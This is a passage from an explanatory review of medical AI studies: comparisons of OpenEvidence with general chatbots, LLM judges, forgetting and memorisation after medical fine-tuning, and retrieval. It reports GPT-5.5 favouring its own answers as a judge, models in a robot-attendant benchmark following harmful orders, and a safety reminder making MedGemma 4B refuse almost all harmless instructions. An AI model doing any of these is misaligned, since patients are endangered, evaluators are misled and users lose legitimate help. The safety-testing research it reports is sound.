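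Eric Oermann, the senior author of the NYU study, offered another explanation in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026). He said that NYU's clinicians tended to ask short questions, while the questions in Feng's study were far longer. The 20 randomly chosen examples that Feng and colleagues published don't support this very well, since each is a single sentence or phrase, such as "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease".

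Both teams used HealthBench, so it offers the best check on whether the source of the questions explains their opposite results. Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions. OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy was 14.1 points, smaller than on its own users' questions but still positive. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence scored about 25 points lower than GPT-5.2 on the same benchmark. The source of the questions may explain part of the disagreement, but not all of it. The two teams also used different methods to mark the HealthBench answers and tested different versions of the systems, with OpenEvidence's answers collected about nine months apart.

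The NYU team used programming interfaces (APIs), which let a program send questions and collect replies, for the general-purpose models. It had to copy the clinical tools' answers from their web pages because neither company offered it an API. Feng and colleagues used an API for OpenEvidence, partly because copying from a web page can spoil the formatting or cut off the text. Such damage could have contributed to OpenEvidence's low mark for clarity. However, most doctors use OpenEvidence's web page, so the NYU team tested the version they know.

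A reviewer suggested that the NYU team match the length or format of the answers. The team declined, arguing that length and layout are part of what a doctor gets from a system. Leaving them unmatched is reasonable for judging usefulness, but it makes it harder to tell whether raters preferred the medical content or the presentation.

Answer length mattered in Feng and colleagues' study. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. Its win difference on accuracy was −23.2 points when its answer was shorter and +2.1 points when it was longer, so it may have lost largely because its answers were short. But length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's success. OpenEvidence's answers were about as long as Gemini's and Claude's, and its win difference on accuracy was still +17.2 points when its answer was shorter.

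The rating method also affects what a result means. Scores from 1 to 4 show whether an answer is acceptable, but most good answers cluster near the top. Direct comparison reveals smaller differences, but a system can win every comparison and still give dangerous advice. Feng and colleagues didn't ask about harm, so their study can't confirm or contradict the NYU results on safety. Their design does have an advantage in measuring accuracy, because specialists are more likely than other doctors to notice subtle errors in their own field.

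The two studies also tested different versions of the systems. OpenEvidence may have improved between February, when the NYU team collected its answers to the hospital questions, and June. No study has tested one fixed set of versions with both methods, so how much each difference contributed is unknown.

### LLM judges and physicians

Feng and colleagues gave the same pairs of answers to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to act as expert physicians. They then compared each judge's ranking of the four systems with the physicians' ranking, using Kendall's tau. Four systems form six pairs, and

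τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The physicians' order for accuracy was OpenEvidence, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5. If a judge's order were OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude, the three pairs with OpenEvidence would match and the other three would be reversed, so tau would be 0.

| Judge | Average tau over the five dimensions |
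|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 |
| All three combined | −0.067 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 |

GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility, even though the names were hidden. Combining the judges didn't remove this bias. All three judges also gave more extreme win differences than the physicians did.

Feng and colleagues report that the judges generally agreed with the physicians on the best system, but GPT-5.5 and the combined panel must each have disagreed on at least one of the five dimensions. The physicians ranked OpenEvidence first on all five. A judge that also ranked it first on every dimension could not have a tau below 0 on any of them, yet GPT-5.5 and the combined panel both have negative average taus.

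These results are a reason for caution about the NYU team's HealthBench scores, which came from three earlier or identical models. But they don't show that LLM judges are simply biased against OpenEvidence, since the judges in Feng's study often ranked it first. HealthBench's marking criteria, which Feng's judges didn't use, may have affected the scores more than any such bias.

Training a judge on physicians' scores may work better. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), 11 physicians gave 9,217 scores to 5,250 responses from clinicians and AI models. The researchers used a small number of physician scores to fine-tune PrecepTron, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They report that PrecepTron agreed with physicians on five clinical tasks about as well as physicians agreed with one another. That would make large evaluations much cheaper, but matching physicians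 isn't a very demanding standard where they disagree as often as they did in the two June studies.

### Objections to the NYU study

*Nature Medicine* published the reviewers' reports with the paper. According to the *Peer Review File*, one reviewer considered the first version too flawed to fix with incremental revisions. The reviewer objected that OpenAI had made HealthBench, the judge and one of the leading models, and that the general-purpose models might have trained on the answers to MedQA and HealthBench because both were public. The reviewer also objected to drawing conclusions about whole categories from two clinical tools and three general-purpose models.

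The NYU team revised the study by adding the hospital questions and the panel of judges, removing the tests that compared the two categories, and dropping a claim that the distinction between clinical and general-purpose models might become artificial. It also agreed that the physicians' ratings were its main evidence and that HealthBench was supplementary. But most of the study's questions still come from the public benchmarks, and news reports often gave all three tests equal weight.

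OpenEvidence attacked the paper soon after it appeared on 12 June, repeating the criticisms of MedQA and HealthBench. It also pointed out that the hospital questions were a late addition and objected that the researchers hadn't explained how they selected them. UpToDate's owner called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce. The complaint about reproducibility has some merit, because the NYU team published its marking scheme and sample questions but not the full set. Feng and colleagues released all their questions, answers and ratings.

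Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence then wrote to the journal's editors to demand a retraction and a public apology. The company also accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest. It said that they had asked for access to its API to power a competing medical AI at NYU, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after OpenEvidence refused.

Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests as its institution and the journal required. The team had submitted the paper on 1 December 2025, more than six months before publication, so it can't have been a hasty reaction to anything that happened in the spring. But we can't tell whether the charge is true without the date of the refused request. NYU Langone does develop its own models, including Lang1, and the paper recommends that hospitals consider building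 such systems. That interest is relevant, but it doesn't show that the 12 blinded physicians rated the answers wrongly.

Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, two outside researchers who spoke to Spichak, found the hospital questions the most convincing part of the paper. Ghassemi thought physicians might rate general-purpose models higher because those models write more fluently. Rodman uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a difficult case. If other doctors divide their questions the same way, each team may have tested the systems on the kind of questions that suited the system that did best in its study.

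### OpenEvidence's role in Feng's study

OpenEvidence approached researchers about a new comparison three days after the NYU paper came out, according to Palmer. The company helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions, emailed the physicians and paid them. None of the new paper's authors is affiliated with OpenEvidence. Feng did the statistical analysis following a plan fixed in advance, without knowing which system was which. The fixed plan and blinding protect the analysis well, but they can't remove any bias in who answered the emails or in which questions doctors send to OpenEvidence.

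OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. The completion rate was 1.6% among existing users and 1.0% among physicians who had never had an account. Physicians who respond to a company's email may think better of its product than those who ignore it. The raters didn't see the systems' names, but regular users might still have recognised OpenEvidence's style or become used to it.

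Feng and colleagues found that OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy was 33.8 points among its users and 22.6 among non-users. Familiarity may therefore have increased the lead, but it can't have caused all of it. The opinions of the other 98.8% of physicians remain unknown.

OpenEvidence's opposition to benchmarks has also been selective. In 2025 it advertised a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam, as Kucharski points out. In July 2026 its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer that the company would give researchers API access case by case, but not for multiple-choice benchmarks. In September it announced a perfect score on MedQA for its new model, Darwin. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, describes this as the first by any system. Some MedQA questions refer to missing pictures, so a perfect score is hard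 to explain by medical knowledge alone, unless the company used a corrected set. The company released three other new models at the same time, so doctors probably no longer use the version that Feng and colleagues tested.

### How doctors use OpenEvidence

The *JAMA* study, published in October 2026, covers how doctors use OpenEvidence but not how accurate its answers are. Three of its authors work for the company. *OpenEvidence* reports that 33.1% of the questions were about treatment and only 13.9% about diagnosis. Feng's study found a similar mix, with treatment and drug side effects as the most common theme. Diagnostic accuracy, which most of the older studies measure, is therefore relevant to a fairly small share of what doctors ask this tool.

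Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of doctors' questions were outside their own field. For example, a heart specialist might ask about a skin infection and would be less likely than a dermatologist to notice a wrong dose. Feng and colleagues' raters judged questions from their own specialty, which makes their accuracy ratings more trustworthy but also means they were better able to catch errors than many of the doctors who rely on the answers.

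## Why errors persist after medical training

The two June studies compared whole products, so neither can show why a system gave a bad answer. Experiments that change one thing at a time are better for this, although most used small models and some used facts unrelated to medicine. The experiments point to several causes, some of which make a medical model worse, while others only make its test scores a poor guide to its advice.

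### Medical text the base model has already learned

Next-word training changes a model most where its predictions are worst, so training on an abstract again changes very little if the base model already gives the right next words a high probability. Jeong and colleagues suggest that general-purpose models may already have trained on the papers that developers use to specialise them. Most developers don't publish their training text, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

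In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) used an indirect test. They gave a model 50 tokens from a document, let it write up to 500 more, and checked for runs of 30 tokens identical to the original.

| Text | Medical model | Copied runs, medical model | Copied runs, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed abstracts | Meditron 7B | 0.50% | 0.51% |
| Full research papers | Meditron 7B | 0.25% | 0.18% |
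| Clinical guidelines | Meditron 7B | 10.48% | 1.23% |
| Hospital notes | Me-LLaMA 13B | 15.32% | 0.10% |

Meditron reproduced abstracts no more often than its base model, Llama 2, which is consistent with Llama 2 having already trained on them. Hospital notes aren't on the open web, and Me-LLaMA reproduced those 150 times as often as the Llama 2 model it was compared with. Me-LLaMA is the larger of the two, and larger models memorise more, but size is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

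This evidence is suggestive at best. With a copying rate of only half a percent, both models could have learned a lot from abstracts or very little. The guideline figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because 192 of the 400 copied passages that Li and colleagues read were the same disclaimer from a website called WikiDoc.

If the explanation is right, medical training should help more when the base model has read little of the training text before. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) provide such a case in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*. They selected 7.3 million medical documents from German web pages and continued training three general-purpose models on them. The average score on four German medical tests rose from 49.7% to 56.5% for Mistral 7B and from 59.1% to 65.3% for Qwen2.5 7B. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, gained only 3 points,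 which could be due to chance. The smaller models may have improved partly because they became better at German, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of medical knowledge.

### Papers in place of patient notes

A model trained on papers has little exposure to the shorthand and sentence fragments in hospital notes. The best test of this cause is still the comparison of T5 models, in which those trained on notes performed better on notes than the general versions did.

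However, training on clinical notes doesn't guarantee better performance. In *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*, Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested GatorTronLlama, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained further on 282 billion tokens, 166 billion of them from the clinical records of University of Florida Health. They fine-tuned it and the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on five writing tasks, such as summarising a hospital stay and listing a patient's active problems. The two models' scores were within 0.01 of each other on every task.

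The scores measure similarity to a reference text, so they could miss a difference in accuracy. A summary can match nearly every word of the reference and still give the wrong diagnosis. None of the test data came from Florida, and what a model learns from one hospital may not transfer to another. GatorTronLlama was also at a disadvantage because it was built on the plain version of Llama, which Meta hadn't trained to follow instructions.

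### Forgetting

A model's skills share the same parameters, so adjusting those parameters to predict medical text better can weaken other skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The training objective doesn't prevent it, because it only penalises poor predictions of the next word. Instruction following is especially vulnerable because research papers contain few examples of instructions being followed, such as a request for three short bullet points and a response in that format.

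Average scores can hide forgetting. Suppose a model goes from 70 to 75 right answers on 100 four-option questions. It may have gained 15 answers and lost 10, and if one of the ten was the antidote to a common poisoning, the other 15 don't make up for it. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count the questions a model got right before training and wrong afterwards. Some of those first answers were lucky guesses, so they subtract

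(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

where k is the number of options. In the example this is 0.30 / 3 × 0.25, or 2.5%, which leaves forgetting of 7.5%.

They applied this measure to general models that had been trained further on code or mathematics. Forgetting was low to moderate, spread over many subjects, and slightly less in larger models. The models also became worse at following instructions. For example, when asked who was president of the United States, a coding model might answer and then add some code. They did not test any medical models, but the training method is the same.

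The clearest evidence that medical training can weaken a model's existing skills comes from the MeditronFO models, four of which followed instructions much less well than their own base models. GatorTronLlama is a weaker example. It scored 0.22 on a similar test, far below the 0.53 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but its own base model never had this skill, so medical training can't have removed it.

Dorfner and colleagues also suspected forgetting. They report that medical models with continued pretraining fell further behind general-purpose models than those with only supervised fine-tuning. But their results on case challenges fit this pattern poorly. OpenBioLLM-8B, which they place in the fine-tuned group, trailed its general-purpose counterpart by 39 points on the *JAMA* cases, a larger gap than for BioMistral or Meditron.

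A cheap remedy is to merge the medical model with a general-purpose one by averaging their parameters:

merged = (1 − α) × medical + α × general

Lyu and colleagues tried this straight-line method and a similar one that follows an arc between the two sets of parameters. At 0.7 of the way towards Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the arc method recovered 98% of that model's instruction-following score and kept a slightly higher medical average, 69.7% against 68.5%. Another merged version, at 0.4, beat both original models on all five writing tasks after fine-tuning. GatorTronLlama may therefore have learned something useful from the notes that it could use only after merging.

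Harmon and colleagues found that merging didn't reliably reduce forgetting, and it can have side effects. After German medical training and merging, Mistral 7B mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, compared with 12 before, while Qwen2.5 7B had no such problem. In a later study of smaller German models, Doll and colleagues found no catastrophic forgetting on general benchmarks after merging. There is good evidence that medical training can damage instruction following, but much less evidence that it erases medical knowledge.

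### Facts that are new to the model

Developers fine-tune medical models partly to teach them facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, showed that teaching new facts this way can make a model worse at recalling facts it already had. They asked PaLM 2, a Google model, simple questions about people, places and organisations, such as who founded a particular company. They asked each question many times with different examples in the prompt, and labelled the fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

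The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on the test questions fell. A simple equation described the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Accuracy is in per cent, K is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned to answer, and U is the same for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown and training continues until the model has learned everything, the equation gives 36.4%. If training stops when the model has learned all the known facts but only a fifth of the unknown ones, it gives 39.7%. Stopping early therefore avoids most of the harm, but the model doesn't learn most of the new facts.

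In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on known facts left out of training. The main model's accuracy on those facts peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown ones. When they trained it on known facts alone, it finished at 96%, so the drop came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

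The researchers then looked for the mechanism by inventing 10,000 places and teaching the model which country each was in. Some had city-like names, such as Bergadena, and others had random codes. Before training, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of each kind of name were to those of real cities.

| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
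|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two parts replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one part replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million invented places, the loss was 39 points for city-like names and at most 4 for codes. A model that had simply run out of room should have lost about as much in both cases. Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as a memory in which a list of numbers, the key, represents each subject. Learning one new fact changes the score of a possible answer to an old question by roughly

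learning rate × answer term × (new key · old key)

The answer term depends on how closely the possible answer matches the newly taught one. The last term is large when the two subjects have similar keys. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also makes it more likely to place Milan in Greece.

If this holds in medicine, the risk could be considerable, because medical names are often similar. Lisinopril and captopril share an ending, and the names of some genes and disease subtypes differ by a single digit. However, neither team tested medical facts, and both trained their models on short questions and answers instead of long documents. There is also some evidence against it, since an LLM judge in the German study that began with Mistral and Qwen2.5 counted fewer hallucinations in both 7B models after medical training and merging.

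Learning new facts may also contribute to errors. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which models became more likely to give newly learned answers, even in unrelated contexts. A medical model with this fault might mention a newly learned drug where it doesn't belong.

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss of old facts by keeping a copy of the model from early in training and adding a penalty whenever the new model's word probabilities moved away from the copy's. Accuracy on the old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts as without the penalty. Developers of medical models could try the same method.

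### Practice in choosing an option

Multiple-choice exam questions test whether a model picks the right option from a list, not whether it asks about allergies, orders a scan or includes a follow-up appointment. Training on thousands of these questions may therefore improve a skill that doctors seldom need from a model.

What a model learns from medical training can be narrow. In *MedINST* (2024), a model fine-tuned on 500,000 medical questions and answers, including MedQA's training questions, scored only 15.4% on MedQA when the paper's benchmark presented the task in its own way. That is well below chance, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. The researchers blame training on a single output format.

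This shows overfitting to a format. It is plausible that exam practice also causes omissions in real advice, but that hasn't been proven. General-purpose models left out necessary tests on NOHARM too, so medical exam training can't be the only cause. A direct test would be to fine-tune one copy of a base model on exam questions and another on complete patient plans, then count what each leaves out.

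### Memorised questions

Memorisation can raise a model's score without reducing its errors in practice. To detect memorisation, Li and colleagues removed an answer option from questions in the MedQA training set and checked whether a model could write the missing option word for word.

| Model | Missing options reproduced |
|---|---|
| First version of LLaMA, 7B | 2.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 6.5% |
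| Med-Llama-3 8B, fine-tuned on MedQA | 15.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 14.2% |
| gpt-oss-20B, fine-tuned on MedQA | 18.8% |

The first LLaMA is a useful baseline because its fine-tuning data are public and don't include MedQA. Fine-tuning clearly increased memorisation, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B already reproduced about one missing option in seven. It may have been trained on the questions, or it may be better at working out the fourth option.

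These were training questions, which developers are allowed to use, so the experiment doesn't show that test questions leaked. The improvement also wasn't all memorisation, because Meditron 7B's accuracy on separate MedQA test questions rose from 27.0% to 47.1% after fine-tuning, though some of that gain probably came from learning the answer format. Leaked test questions are a serious possibility for any public benchmark, but nobody has reliably measured how many points they add to medical scores.

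Memorised text also tends to stay in the model after fine-tuning. Of the guideline passages that Meditron copied before or after fine-tuning when given long prompts, it copied 87% both times. If a memorised guideline later changes, fine-tuning on other tasks may not remove the old version.

### Smaller and older models

Many specialised models perform worse than general-purpose ones because their base models were weaker. Jeong and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B, which has no medical specialisation, outperformed Meditron 70B on a public ranking of medical exam scores. Meditron has almost nine times as many parameters, but it was built from the previous generation of Llama.

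In the German models, medical training made up for only part of a difference in size. Before training, an LLM judge preferred Qwen2.5 7B's answers to those of the 24B Mistral Small only 9% of the time. Afterwards the figure was 31%, so the smaller model still lost most comparisons. The evidence that model size contributes to these errors is strong, and size explains many headline results in which a general-purpose model beats a medical one. It can't explain why a medical model would lose to its own base model, since the two are the same size.

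### Harmful instructions to robotic attendants

Some researchers want language models to control robots that help in patients' rooms. A safe model would have to refuse harmful orders as well as understand medicine. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested in April whether 72 models would refuse 270 harmful instructions, such as "The emergency alarm panel is sounding. Ignore it." The test did not involve a real robot. Each model received a description of the room and a list of 11 things the robot could do, and replied with a plan or a refusal. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the response violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

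Nakao and Takemoto paired 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. On average, the models violated the principles in 54.4% of cases. The medical model had a lower violation rate in seven of the pairs, and the average difference of 3.4 percentage points in favour of the medical models could easily be due to chance (p = 0.451). With only 14 pairs, the test could have missed a modest effect. The UltraMedical models were safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. MedGemma was less safe at 4B and safer at 27B.

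Unsafe answers may persist because medical fine-tuning mostly rewards a model for answering. Learning that potassium can stop the heart doesn't teach a model to refuse someone who asks for a dangerous dose. Among models with public parameters, larger and newer models violated the principles less often, and size and release date each predicted safety independently.

Some of the study's judgements are debatable. One of the "harmful" instructions is to immediately increase the oxygen from a life support machine, which might be what a patient needs. Adding a reminder to behave responsibly to the prompt lowered the average violation rate of the 17 least safe models only from 90.1% to 84.6%. The reminder also made MedGemma 4B refuse 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%, which would make the robot useless.

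### How retrieval helps and misleads

Retrieval doesn't change a model's parameters, so it can't erase what the model has already learned. But the model has to combine the retrieved text with what its parameters already encode, and the two may conflict.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested whether models adopt false information from a text they are given, using more than 1,200 questions in six subject areas, including drug doses. Six leading models received a passage containing the answer, which had been altered with changes ranging from subtle to absurd. Models that had answered correctly without the passage adopted the false answer more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the false value was far from the truth, and more often when their initial confidence was low. Models are therefore more likely to adopt a dose that is wrong by a factor of two than one that is wrong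 by a factor of a thousand. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may adopt false answers less often.

An invented example shows how good a search has to be. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly alone and 95% with a correct passage. With a wrong passage, it gives up 60% of its right answers, which leaves 32%. If the search returns a correct passage for a share r of questions and a wrong one for the rest, the overall accuracy is

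0.95r + 0.32(1 − r)

At r = 0.9 this is 88.7%, a clear improvement. Below about r = 0.76, the model would do better without the search. A stronger model needs a better search because it has more right answers that a bad search could turn wrong.

Accurate but irrelevant passages can also do harm, as the textbook paragraphs added to MedQA questions did. Retrieval works best when the source holds the exact answer and the question identifies the right record, as with gene names. Joy and Su compared the same models with and without retrieval, so their test is good evidence of the benefit. Doll and colleagues, who study medical training, recommend adding retrieval when factual precision matters most.

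### Where specialisation works

Each successful case had at least one of four features: data that the base model lacked, a narrow task, a connection to a live source, or a system adapted to a known group of users.

| Case | Result | Likely source of the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Lang1, predictions from hospital notes | Beat far larger general-purpose models | One hospital group's own records, narrow tasks |
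| MedGemma 4B, microscope images | 69.8%, base model 37.1% | Private image collections |
| German medical training of 7B models | Gains of 6 to 7 points | Text that was probably scarce in the original training |
| BioGPT, breast imaging reports | 63 of 64 BI-RADS categories correct | Narrow task with the answer in the text |
| GeneGenie with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4%, best unaided model 15.8% | Live gene databases |
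| DeepRare with GPT-4o | 54.7%, GPT-4o alone 26.1% | Case bank, web search and older diagnostic programs |
| OpenEvidence, its own users' questions | Physicians preferred it to three general-purpose models | Medical sources, perhaps adaptation to its users |

A pattern found only among successes may be coincidental, and these four features don't guarantee success. GatorTronLlama was trained on billions of words of hospital notes and gained almost nothing by itself. OpenEvidence did worse than general-purpose models on questions from another hospital's staff. Still, the pattern fits the causes above. Training again on public papers gives a model little new information, whereas a hospital's records or a current database can supply what it lacks.

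Li and colleagues tested whether training on local data improves diagnosis. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health and tested it on other patients from the same system. Its first diagnosis was right for 54.8% of patients, up from 48.6% before fine-tuning. Accuracy rose more in some specialties, by 11.0 percentage points in cardiology and 12.6 in nephrology. Med-Llama-3, which had already been trained on medical text, did only slightly better than Llama 3 after the same fine-tuning, so the hospital's own records seem to have mattered more than the general medical text.

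Fine-tuning improved the Llama model's diagnostic accuracy, but the model also reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected patient information, including names, dates and places, in 10,000 outputs. The researchers had deliberately left these details in the records to measure the risk, and a hospital would normally remove them before training. But an automatic tool for finding them missed 30 in a sample of 200 outputs, and the same sample contained 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of drug use. Stopping the training early wouldn't have solved the problem, because Med-Llama-3's copying had already increased substantially by the third or fourth pass through the records, while its diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.
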